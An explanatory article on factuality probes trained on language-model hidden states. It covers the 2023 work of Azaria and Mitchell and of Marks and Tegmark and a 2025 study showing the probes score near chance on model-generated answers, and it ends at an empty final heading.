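# Factuality probes trained on curated true/false statements and tested on claims that language models generate

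## How probes read truth from hidden states, and what was found in 2023

A factuality probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true using numbers from inside a language model. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the two are hard to tell apart by their wording. If the model's internal activity differs between true and false sentences, a probe could flag the false ones as the model writes them, without looking anything up.

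Two studies from 2023 made the idea prominent. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe that labelled statements correctly 71 or 83 per cent of the time, depending on the language model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, presented evidence that true and false statements separate along a single direction inside the model. Both pairs trained their probes on statements collected for the purpose, but the probes are meant for claims that a model writes itself. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later tested how well Azaria and Mitchell's result holds for such claims and found accuracy not far above chance.

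### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns a token's list of numbers into a new list. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell used each have 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the hidden state at a statement's last token, because models of this kind process text from left to right and have processed the whole statement only at that point.

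To train a probe, a researcher runs many labelled statements through the language model, stores one hidden state for each, and fits a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. This does not change the language model. The probe outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a statement counts as true if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 unless someone tunes it.

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. On a set that is half true and half false, guessing gives 50 per cent. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The two measures can differ widely. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8 has an AUC of 1, the maximum, but at a threshold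 of 0.5 it labels every statement true, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50 per cent.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, with p the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it,

$$PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more expected. The probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every added word because it is a product of the token probabilities, whereas perplexity averages over the length. Perplexity matters here because true statements are often more expected than false ones, so a probe could appear to detect truth when it has only learned to separate expected from unexpected text.

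### Azaria and Mitchell's probe

In a paper posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell argued that telling true statements from false ones helps a model predict text well, so its hidden states should reflect the difference. For example, the most likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is a remark that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about other planets. A later paper, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, supports this reasoning in a toy setting, using training data in which factual statements occur alongside other factual statements. The networks first memorised single facts, then slowly learned to separate true from false, which improved their predictions.

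One explanation Azaria and Mitchell give for why a model with such a trace still writes falsehoods is that it commits to one token at a time. "Smallest" is a plausible word after "Pluto is the" because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences continue from there. When they gave GPT-4 the beginning "Pluto is the smallest", it called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. A trace of the error may form only once the sentence is complete.

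To look for signs of truth in hidden states, Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly labeled statements on several separate topics. They found no suitable collection, so they built the True-False dataset, which has 6,084 statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They generated the statements on the first five topics from tables. The table of elements, for example, had a row for each element with its atomic number, symbol, standard state and other properties. They filled a template with a value from one row to make a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make the false counterpart, they used the value from another random row, which gave hydrogen the atomic number 34. They drew again if the two values matched. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people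 checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either checker questioned.

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) is a feedforward network, in which numbers pass in one direction through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a single output between 0 and 1. It was trained for five epochs (passes through the training data), and its settings were not tuned. The language models were Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which have about 6.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Separate probes were trained on the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last layers because nobody knew which layer would hold information about whether a statement is true.

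They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, so the probe tested on cities was trained only on the other five topics. This rules out a probe that has merely learned facts about cities. It is less effective at ruling out a probe that has learned to recognise odd pairings of a subject with a random value, because five of the six topics use such pairings. Servedio and colleagues later built new test statements to address this weakness.

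The best average accuracy was 71.0 per cent for OPT-6.7b, at layer 20, and 83.0 per cent for Llama 2-7b, at layer 16. Accuracy varied widely by topic. At these layers, it was 81 per cent on cities and 61 per cent on animals for OPT-6.7b, and 92 per cent on cities and 69 per cent on elements for Llama 2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell conjectured that the models' training text contained more information about cities and companies than about elements and rarer animals.

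Simpler methods did much worse. A probe of the same design on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, averaged 54 per cent accuracy. Showing OPT-6.7b three or five labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true also gave 54 per cent. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56 per cent. So the hidden states of OPT-6.7b carried information that prompting the model with examples or comparing these probabilities did not reveal.

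To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again. Accuracy on the training data was 62.5 per cent, against 86.4 per cent with the real labels. The network is evidently too small, or trained too briefly, to learn thousands of arbitrary labels, so with the real labels it must exploit some regularity in the hidden states. The test cannot show whether that regularity is truth.

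The probe was also compared with the most obvious rival, the probability of the sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" a probability about 400 times lower than "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", presumably because few people write the former. The probe scored the true sentence 0.64 and the false one 0.08. It wrongly gave 0.05 to the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player. These few chosen examples show that the probe does more than copy the raw sentence probability, which depends heavily on length and rare words, but they don't establish whether it tracks truth or plausibility in general.

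### The first test on generated sentences

The same paper contains a small test on text that the model wrote. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the dataset and let it write the next sentence, always taking the most probable word. They removed sentences that made no factual claim, which left 245. Three people checked each sentence by searching the web. They agreed 97.8 per cent of the time on average, and the majority judged 48.6 per cent of the sentences true. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes for this test on the whole True-False dataset and on none of the generated sentences.

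At threshold 0.5, accuracy ranged from 56 to 64 per cent. The table sets these results beside the earlier ones for the same model.

| Layer of OPT-6.7b | True-False dataset, topic left out | Generated sentences, threshold 0.5 | Generated sentences, tuned threshold | AUC on generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 65.0% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
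| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 71.3% | 0.76 |
| Last | 64.5% | 61.9% | 70.5% | 0.76 |

The earliest results already showed a drop on generated text. Layer 20, which had done best, lost the most, almost 11 points. Layer 28 lost less than two and became the best layer, and Azaria and Mitchell wrote that they had no good guess why. With 245 sentences, the sampling error is about three points, so the loss at layer 20 is hard to attribute to chance.

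The AUC values suggest that the threshold caused part of the problem. The probes classified roughly 70 per cent of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30 per cent of the generated sentences to choose a better threshold and tested on the rest. The chosen thresholds averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy rose to at most 71 per cent. That equals the best average on the True-False dataset but is well below the 81 per cent that the probe had reached on cities and companies, the topics that Azaria and Mitchell had expected generated text to resemble. Choosing a threshold this way also requires labelled generated sentences, which someone who wants to use a probe on a model's output may not have.

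Azaria and Mitchell suggested that generated sentences are more open than template sentences, so their truth is less clear-cut. All three checkers marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, for example, though Azaria and Mitchell held that it is true in winter. They also suspected that the probe might call any plausible sentence true, which would account for the high thresholds. This second explanation is harder to dismiss than the first, which is not very convincing. The checkers hardly ever disagreed, and GPT-4, asked to judge the same sentences, matched their verdicts 84.4 per cent of the time, so most of the sentences evidently had a truth value that a capable judge could find.

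They deliberately kept generated sentences out of the training data because they wanted to know whether the model represents truth in general, and a probe trained on such sentences could learn which sorts of sentence a model tends to get right. They also expected that, in practice, training on generated sentences would be "likely to yield much higher accuracy". Servedio and colleagues later tested that expectation.

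### Marks and Tegmark's truth direction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (July 2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on new material and reported that it failed to generalise "in very basic ways". It failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that fails this way has probably learned something that correlates with truth in its training data, such as a close association between a city and its country, and that association remains when "not" reverses the meaning.

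Marks and Tegmark studied the problem in October 2023 using two models with 13 billion parameters. Their revised version, published in 2024, used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tried to keep their statements simple and uncontroversial. One dataset has 1,496 sentences of the form "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Another has 354 statements about the English meaning of Spanish words, and two more, with 1,980 statements each, compare numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y"). Other datasets negate the city and translation statements or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

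The researchers tried to avoid small regularities that a probe might exploit. For example, when they paired a city with a wrong country, they chose each country as often as it occurred in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. They also used harder and messier test sets from other researchers, including the company statements from the True-False dataset.

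In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which hidden states to probe. They gave the model a few statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement, and measured which label it would give the new one. They ran a true and a false version of the new statement, copied single hidden states from one run into the other, and recorded how much each copy shifted the model's verdict. The states that mattered were those over the word that differed between the two versions, those just before the answer, and, in a band of early-to-middle layers, those over the punctuation that ends the statement. They trained their probes on this last group.

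Plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, the hidden states of simple statements fall into two visible groups, true and false. A straight line can separate them, so Marks and Tegmark could use a much simpler probe than SAPLMA. Take the average hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average of the false ones, μ⁻. The difference between them is the truth direction, and the probe's score for a hidden state x depends on how far x lies along it:

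$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For new statements from the same dataset, they used a variant, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group. This variant corrects for other features that overlap with truth. They did not rely on logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, because it tilts its direction to cancel a second feature that overlaps with truth in the training data. The tilt helps on similar data, but it moves the probe's direction away from the direction of truth.

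Before probing, Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average hidden state from every hidden state in that dataset. On a balanced dataset, this puts the threshold about midway between the true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell's probe did not have this advantage on the 245 sentences. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged in the 2023 version of their paper that many of their training sets did not determine where the threshold should lie, and left that problem to others.

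The main evidence comes from transfer tests, in which a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers and tested them on the Spanish translations. The probes scored above 95 per cent for both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, with all three fitting methods. The two datasets share neither topic nor sentence form, so this is a stricter test than leaving out one topic of the True-False dataset.

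Probes did not always transfer this well between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the direction found on city statements was roughly at right angles to the one found on their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Marks and Tegmark took these results as a sign that the model represents truth alongside other features, which correlate with truth in some datasets and correlate inversely with it in others. *Truth is Universal* addressed the same failure on negated statements, and its classifier later reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple true and false statements.

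The direction might represent plausible text rather than truth, and the negated statements are a good test of this. After the words "China is not a country in", the first model Marks and Tegmark studied gave "Asia" as its top prediction, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability, measured with the 70-billion-parameter model, was -0.63 across the negated city statements and -0.89 across the negated translations. A probe for plausibility would therefore do badly on these statements, yet truth probes often did well. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on a dataset they called "likely", which contains 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that end in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. These probes learned only plausibility. They did well on the plain translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, and worse than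 chance on some of the datasets where the correlation is negative.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this direction. They added θ to the hidden states while the model processed false translations and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as firmly as it does true ones. With the direction from city statements and their negations, the effect on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression probe trained on the same statements gave 0.33 and 0.52.

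In the same experiment, the difference-in-means direction from the "likely" dataset scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it should contain no information about truth. Marks and Tegmark called this surprising and pointed to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations, the only statements on which they tried the intervention. This makes the intervention weaker evidence than the transfer to negated statements that the probes detect truth rather than plausibility.

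They found that probes transferred better in the larger models and concluded that "at scale" language models compute whether a statement is true and represent the result along a line. In their view, smaller models represent more superficial features that match truth only within a narrow dataset. Both models that Azaria and Mitchell probed are of the smaller kind.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that, because their statements are clear and simple, their results cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their definition of true and false statements excludes answers to questions, such as "What country is Paris in? France". The closest they came to generated text was a borrowed set of claims written by GPT-3 and labelled by people, from which they kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed. None of their datasets consists of factual claims written by the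 model under test.

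## How the new test statements were built

To test SAPLMA on such claims, Servedio and colleagues built two kinds of test set, with separate versions for Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b. The refined True-False dataset keeps the original's templates but uses false statements to which the model under test assigns about the same probability as the true ones. The generated-answer datasets contain true and false sentences that the model generated in answer to questions.

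### Faults in the True-False dataset

Servedio and colleagues found four faults in the original dataset, one of which is its rigid templates. Statements about a company's business always link the company's name to an industry with the words "operates in the industry of", so a probe trained on them may fail when the same fact is worded differently.

Another fault is that the statements come from tables, so they may be unlike anything the model would write. A model would rarely produce "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and a probe that catches this error may still miss the errors models make. True statements can be unusual too, since an obscure fact may have a high perplexity.

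Azaria and Mitchell also did not check whether each model had learned the facts in their dataset. They wanted facts that were present in the training data, and they drew on public sources such as Wikipedia's list of inventors and the Forbes Global 2000. If a model hasn't learned a particular fact, its hidden states give no basis for separating the true version from the false one, and the probe's failure is not evidence about whether the model encodes truth.

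The last fault is that some facts have fewer possible values than others. The standard state of an element is solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of many countries. Servedio and colleagues argue that facts with few possible values are easier to judge, which may bias the results.

### Choosing plausible false statements

The refined dataset starts from the same tables. For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues collected every other value of the property in the data and put each into the template. This gives a set C of candidate sentences, one of which is true. The model under test then computes the perplexity PP of each candidate.

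They keep a fact only if its true sentence ranks among the k candidates with the lowest perplexity, where

$$k = \alpha\,|C|, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

and |C| is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the true sentence has to be among the ten most expected. The reason for this filter is that a probe can only be expected to find a truth signal for facts that the model knows, and they take a low perplexity as a sign that it does. The cutoff grows with the number of candidates so that it is equally strict for properties with many values and properties with few. It works badly for very small sets, however. For the three standard states, k is 0.3, so unless the program rounds up, no such fact can pass.

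The next filter applies to the false sentences. A false candidate c stays in the running if

$$PP(c) < (1+\beta)\,PP(\text{true}), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

This is meant to imitate a real hallucination, in which the model gives similar probabilities to the truth and a plausible alternative. Perplexity averages over tokens, so under this tight limit a false sentence of ten tokens can be at most about 2.6 times (1.1 to the tenth power) less probable than a true sentence of the same length.

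The surviving candidates form a set C\*. Each gets a normalised perplexity, a plausibility score s and a probability P of being chosen:

$$\text{NormPP}(c) = \frac{PP(c) - \min_{C} PP}{\max_{C} PP - \min_{C} PP}, \qquad s(c) = e^{-\text{NormPP}(c)}, \qquad P(c) = \frac{s(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C^{*}} s(c')}$$

The program takes the minimum and maximum over all the candidates in C, including those already rejected. It then keeps the ten highest-scoring candidates (top-k sampling, where this k is a separate setting from the cutoff above). It narrows these to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 (nucleus sampling) and draws one false sentence from that group.

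One of the published examples is "Tantalum has the symbol Ta". In the original dataset, its false counterpart gave tantalum the symbol for caesium, Cs. With Llama 2-7b, the new procedure chose Tm, the symbol for thulium. The perplexities in the table below are invented to show how the procedure could make such a choice. Suppose there are 118 symbols, one for each element, and the least expected has a perplexity of 138.

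| Symbol in the sentence | Invented perplexity | Below 1.1 × 40 = 44? | NormPP | Score s | Probability P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tm | 38 | yes | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.342 |
| Ta (true) | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Tb | 41 | yes | 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.332 |
| Ti | 43 | yes | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.326 |
| Cs | 70 | no | – | – | – |
| Least expected symbol | 138 | no | – | – | – |

The cutoff k is 11.8 and the true sentence ranks second, so the fact stays in. Cs is far above the limit and drops out. The three remaining candidates have almost the same probability, although the formula is supposed to favour the more plausible ones. Their perplexities are close together on a scale that extends to the least expected symbol, so they hardly differ after normalisation. Even two candidates at opposite ends of the scale would differ in score only by a factor of e, about 2.7. Nucleus sampling changes little here,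 because it takes all three candidates to reach a combined probability of 0.9. In practice, the choice is close to a random draw from the false values that pass the limit, so the limit affects the result more than the differences in probability do.

Tm also has a lower perplexity than the true symbol. The procedure allows this because the second filter sets only an upper limit. Servedio and colleagues report that false statements in the refined dataset often have lower perplexity than true ones, and that both kinds have much lower perplexity than in the original. A probe that treated low-perplexity sentences as true would therefore do poorly on the refined dataset.

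The two filters conflict. If a model gives every false version of a fact a much higher perplexity than the true one, no false candidate passes the limit and the fact is dropped. The remaining facts are those whose true sentence has one of the lowest perplexities and for which at least one false sentence has a perplexity that is lower or only slightly higher. This selection fits the aim of imitating hallucinations, but it leaves out the facts that the model has learned best.

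The refined dataset has 1,570 statements for Llama 2-7b and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b, half of them true.

| Topic | Original dataset | Refined, Llama 2-7b | Refined, OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 674 | 756 |
| Inventions | 876 | 336 | 202 |
| Elements | 930 | 118 | 220 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 116 | 114 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 326 | 310 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | – | – |

The scientific facts are left out because ChatGPT wrote them, so there is no table to take other values from. For cities, Servedio and colleagues used only statements that place a city in a country. They left out statements that say a name belongs to a city or to a country, because these have only two possible values and might be too easy.

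The animals and elements topics shrank most. With 116 statements, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is almost five percentage points, so small differences on these topics could easily be due to chance. Cities now make up more than 40 per cent of the statements for each model. The two models are also tested on different statements, so comparing them is less direct than on the original dataset.

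### Perplexity as a sign of knowledge

Servedio and colleagues themselves doubt that perplexity is a reliable guide to what a model knows. They cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which tested methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity and so ranks texts in the same order. For Wikipedia passages, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, hardly better than guessing. It did clearly better only on computer code from GitHub, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.71.

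This result applies only indirectly to the filter, because Duan and colleagues tested whether a model had seen a particular passage, whereas the filter is supposed to detect whether it has learned a fact. A model can learn tantalum's symbol from many pages without ever seeing the template sentence. Overlap between texts also causes part of the difficulty that Duan and colleagues describe. In the Wikipedia passages that the models had not been trained on, about a third of the seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the training data.

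The filter also has an advantage over comparing unrelated passages, because it ranks sentences that share a template and a subject. The shared template keeps sentence length nearly constant, but some values are still more common than others.

The refined dataset gives a more direct reason for doubt. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models consistently gave certain values a low perplexity whatever the subject was. If a model favoured "United States" after the name of any city, the true sentence would pass the filter for every American city, including those the model knows nothing about. The favoured values would also recur in false statements about other cities, making the dataset less varied. The perplexity method has no safeguard like Marks and Tegmark's balancing of countries.

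One alternative is to ask the model whether each statement is true. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), a study of how models behave when told to lie, also started from the True-False dataset and kept only the statements that the chat version of Llama 2-7b labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85. This checks knowledge more directly than perplexity does, but it favours easy statements, so it would suit a test of subtle errors less well than it suited a study of lying. It would also be hard to apply to OPT-6.7b, which did little better than chance when prompted to label statements.

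### Sentences that the model wrote

The refined dataset still uses templates filled only with values from a table. For the generated-answer datasets, Servedio and colleagues therefore had the model write both the true and the false sentences. They took questions with known answers from existing collections, mainly TriviaQA, whose questions come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites.

The prompt begins with ten example questions, each followed by a full-sentence answer written by hand. For instance, the answer to the question of which country Angola gained independence from in 1975 is "Angola achieved independence from Portugal in 1975." The new question comes last, and the model continues the pattern. The full sentences matter because "Portugal" on its own would be neither true nor false.

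The model answers each question ten times. Each token is sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, from at most the 50 most probable tokens and within a nucleus of 0.95. Sampling produces more varied answers than always taking the most probable token, but it can also produce errors by chance. Azaria and Mitchell listed this as one reason a model might write something false despite having information to the contrary. The program then removes repeated answers and answers of fewer than five tokens.

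OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labels the answers. It receives the question, the model's answer, the reference answer from the collection and three examples of how to judge, and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reference answer includes alternative names, which help when the model's answer uses a different form, but some are odd, such as "Banishment" and "Transported for life" for a question about the band Exile. Servedio and colleagues checked the datasets for inconsistencies but acknowledge that a more thorough check by people would help.

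The last step selects the questions. If v is the label of each of the K answers to question i, the share of correct answers is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{i,k}$$

and a question stays in the dataset only if

$$|p_i - 0.5| < \tau, \qquad K = 10,\ \tau = 0.1$$

Taken literally, this means exactly five of the ten answers must be correct, because four or six would differ from one half by 0.1, which is not within the tolerance. Servedio and colleagues reason that a model that nearly always answers correctly knows the fact, and one that nearly always answers wrongly knows it partly or not at all. They take mixed answers to mean that the model has the knowledge but tends to hallucinate. They keep only the mixed cases because they assume that a model can encode the truth of a claim only if it knows something about the subject. The filter also balances the datasets and supplies true and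 false sentences about the same fact.

The examples from Llama 2-7b include seven sentences about whom Guinevere married. Four are labelled true, among them "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur". The three labelled false name Lancelot, "Sir Lancelot" and a "Sir Leonne". If these are all the distinct answers, the share of correct ones is 4/7, or about 0.57, which is within the tolerance. These false sentences are much harder to dismiss than a claim that zebras fly. Lancelot was Guinevere's lover in the same legend, and the sentences about him are worded like the true one about Arthur.

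Mixed answers do not prove that the model knows the fact, though, because a model that guesses between two obvious options would also be right half the time. This is less of a concern for questions like the one about Guinevere, where blind guessing would seldom produce Arthur. The filter also removes every fact that the model states reliably, which may itself make the probe's task harder.

According to the formulas, the final dataset contains each answer and its label but not the question. This matches the True-False dataset, in which every statement stands alone. It works for "Guinevere was married to Arthur" but less well for an answer whose meaning depends on the question. The label records whether the answer was correct for the question, which can differ from whether the sentence is true. For example, if someone asks in which English city an actress was born and the model writes only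 that she was born in England, the sentence is true but a strict judge would mark the answer wrong.

Servedio and colleagues used only the validation part of TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions to limit computation, which yielded 4,978 sentences for Llama 2-7b and 5,242 for OPT-6.7b. Instead of leaving one topic out of the training data, they leave out one of the 14 websites the questions came from. Two general quiz websites may well ask about the same subjects, so this separates training from test material less cleanly than leaving out all the statements about cities.

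They applied the same method to two other collections. TruthfulQA, whose questions test whether models repeat common human falsehoods, gave 842 sentences for Llama 2-7b and 331 for OPT-6.7b. It is not divided into topics, so they split its sentences randomly into training and test halves. SQuAD 2.0, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, gave 760 sentences for Llama 2-7b and 421 for OPT-6.7b. These cover only the five most common topics in its validation set: economic inequality, the immune system, the Rhine, Warsaw and the Yuan dynasty. Some topics have very few sentences. For OPT-6.7b, only 53 are about the Yuan dynasty, so an accuracy near 50 per cent on that topic has a sampling error of about seven points.

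## What the probes scored, and what that means for the 2023 findings

Servedio and colleagues first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on the original True-False dataset, then tested SAPLMA on the new datasets. For each new dataset, they trained one set of probes on True-False and another on sentences of the same kind as the test. The table shows accuracy at threshold 0.5 for the layers that did best in the original study, layer 16 of Llama 2-7b and layer 20 of OPT-6.7b. About half the sentences in every test are true, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

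| Test sentences | Llama, trained on True-False dataset | Llama, trained on same kind as test | OPT, trained on True-False dataset | OPT, trained on same kind as test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False dataset, five topics | 83.2% | – | 71.9% | – |
| Refined True-False dataset | 74.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| TriviaQA answers | 59.3% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 answers | 56.2% | 53.5% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
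| TruthfulQA answers | 50.8% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 52.4% |

Each figure is a simple average over topics, quiz websites or, for TruthfulQA, two random splits. The first row leaves out the scientific facts because the refined dataset has none.

### The reproduction

Azaria and Mitchell supplied their code on request. The code draws the false values at random without a fixed seed, so Servedio and colleagues could not regenerate the dataset and used the published statements instead. They trained 20 probes for each layer, whereas the original study averaged over three.

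Across all six topics, accuracy was 82.8 per cent for Llama 2-7b at layer 16 (83.0 in the original) and 71.1 per cent for OPT-6.7b at layer 20 (71.0 in the original). Accuracy on individual topics differed more from the original. At Llama's last layer, accuracy on inventions rose from 67 to 75 per cent, which suggests that three probes were too few to give a stable figure there.

The drop on generated text replicated as well. On the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated for the 2023 study, the new probes scored 56 to 64 per cent at threshold 0.5, the same range as before. Tuning the threshold raised the best result to 73 per cent.

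### Plausible false statements

On the refined dataset, accuracy fell by between six and nine points, depending on the model and the training data. The drop varied widely by topic. For Llama probes trained on the old statements, accuracy at layer 16 fell from 92 to 89 per cent on cities and from 70 to 68 on elements, but from 79 to 58 on animals. Many of the old false statements about animals were absurd, like the flying zebra, which may explain why accuracy fell most on that topic.

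The simple average overstates the loss somewhat, because it gives the 116 statements about animals as much weight as the 674 about cities. With both datasets weighted by the refined dataset's mix of topics, the probes score 87 per cent on the old statements. On the refined statements, probes trained on the old dataset score 81 per cent and probes trained on the refined dataset score 84 per cent.

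These scores are hard to explain by perplexity alone, because a probe that only favoured expected text would do poorly on the refined dataset. Servedio and colleagues take the result as support for Azaria and Mitchell's view that hidden states contain information about truth. That conclusion is reasonable for Llama 2-7b but weaker for OPT-6.7b, whose scores on animals ranged from 38 to 56 per cent across layers and training sets. The test is also narrow, because the old and new statements use the same templates and differ mainly in the values filled in.

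Training on the refined statements made little difference at the best layers, even though the refined dataset is much smaller. At layer 16, a Llama probe tested on cities scored 93 per cent when trained on 896 refined statements and 89 per cent when trained on about 4,600 old ones. In Llama's later layers, probes trained on the refined statements scored lower, by about six points on average at layers 24 and 28.

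The probes misclassified some template statements with high confidence. A Llama probe trained on the old dataset gave 0.998 to the claim that tellurium has the atomic number 82, which is lead's number. It gave only 0.113 to a true description of mercury as a liquid used in thermometers.

### Sentences that the models wrote

Accuracy fell much further on the answers to TriviaQA questions, even for probes trained on other answers by the same model. The best average was 59.4 per cent for Llama 2-7b, at layer 16, and 58.3 per cent for OPT-6.7b, at layers 20 and 24. At Llama's best layer, accuracy ranged from 54 to 65 per cent across websites, and the highest score came from a site with only 139 sentences.

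The probes still beat chance by nine points. With about 5,000 sentences, the sampling error is under one point. Accounting for sentences that answer the same question would make the error somewhat larger, but not large enough to explain the lead. So there is a weak signal, but it is far too weak for a useful detector.

Tuning the threshold lowered Llama's average at every layer by about one point, and OPT's score at layer 20 from 58.3 to 56.7 per cent. On Azaria and Mitchell's 245 sentences, tuning had added five to nine points, because those probes classified too many sentences as true. A probe trained on a balanced set of generated answers should have less of this bias and so leave little for tuning to correct.

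Probes trained on the True-False dataset did almost as well on the same answers. Their averages ranged from 55.8 to 59.3 per cent across the layers of Llama 2-7b and from 53.5 to 57.7 per cent for OPT-6.7b. The best averages for the two kinds of training differ by less than one percentage point for each model.

Training the probes on generated answers restored almost none of the accuracy lost on generated text. This suggests that the difference between template statements and generated sentences is not the whole explanation for the poor results. A shortage of training data is not an obvious explanation either, because the probes learned from roughly 4,000 to 5,000 answers, not many fewer than the 6,084 statements in the True-False dataset.

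Servedio and colleagues present the other two collections as further support. The TruthfulQA scores are at chance level, between 46 and 57 per cent in every condition. But half of OPT's TruthfulQA set is only about 165 sentences. The sampling error is therefore almost four points, and a weak signal like the one in the TriviaQA answers could easily go unnoticed.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores vary widely. On OPT-6.7b's 72 sentences about the immune system, a probe trained on the True-False dataset scored 71 per cent at layer 20 but 54 per cent at layer 16. A probe trained on the other SQuAD topics scored 44 per cent at layer 20. At the layers in the table, probes trained on SQuAD scored lower than those trained on True-False for both models, though some of the OPT probes were trained on fewer than 300 sentences. Neither collection contradicts the TriviaQA result, but both are too small to add much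 to it.

### Two questions and their scores

Servedio and colleagues published the scores that probes trained on data from the other quiz websites gave to some of Llama 2-7b's answers. These six answers respond to two of the questions.

| Sentence | True? | Probe score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk. | No | 0.851 | True |
| Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk. | Yes | 0.794 | True |
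| The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'. | Yes | 0.488 | False |
| South Korea held its first 'Grand Prix' motor race in 2010. | Yes | 0.305 | False |
| South Korea held its first 'Grand Prix' motor race in 1999. | No | 0.291 | False |
| South Korea hosted its first 'Grand Prix' motor race in 1966. | No | 0.182 | False |

The false sentence about Roquefort scores higher than both true ones. Any threshold low enough to accept a true sentence therefore also accepts the claim about cow's milk, so no threshold can classify all three correctly. The two true sentences state the same fact in different words, yet their scores differ by 0.306, while changing "sheep's" to "cow's" changes the score by only 0.057.

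The probe scores the true Grand Prix sentence higher than the two false ones. But all three scores fall below 0.5, so it wrongly labels the true sentence false too. A threshold of 0.30 would classify all three correctly.

That threshold would fail on another of the published questions, which asks about the first poet buried at Poets' Corner in Westminster Abbey. The false answer, Sir John Suckling, scored 0.373, while two sentences correctly naming Geoffrey Chaucer scored 0.551 and 0.456. A threshold of 0.40 would separate these answers but reject the true sentence about the Grand Prix. So a probe can rank the answers to each question correctly even though no single threshold works for both questions. A few chosen examples can't show how common this is, and Servedio and colleagues do not report how often a true answer outscores a false one to the same question.

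### What remains of Azaria and Mitchell's claims

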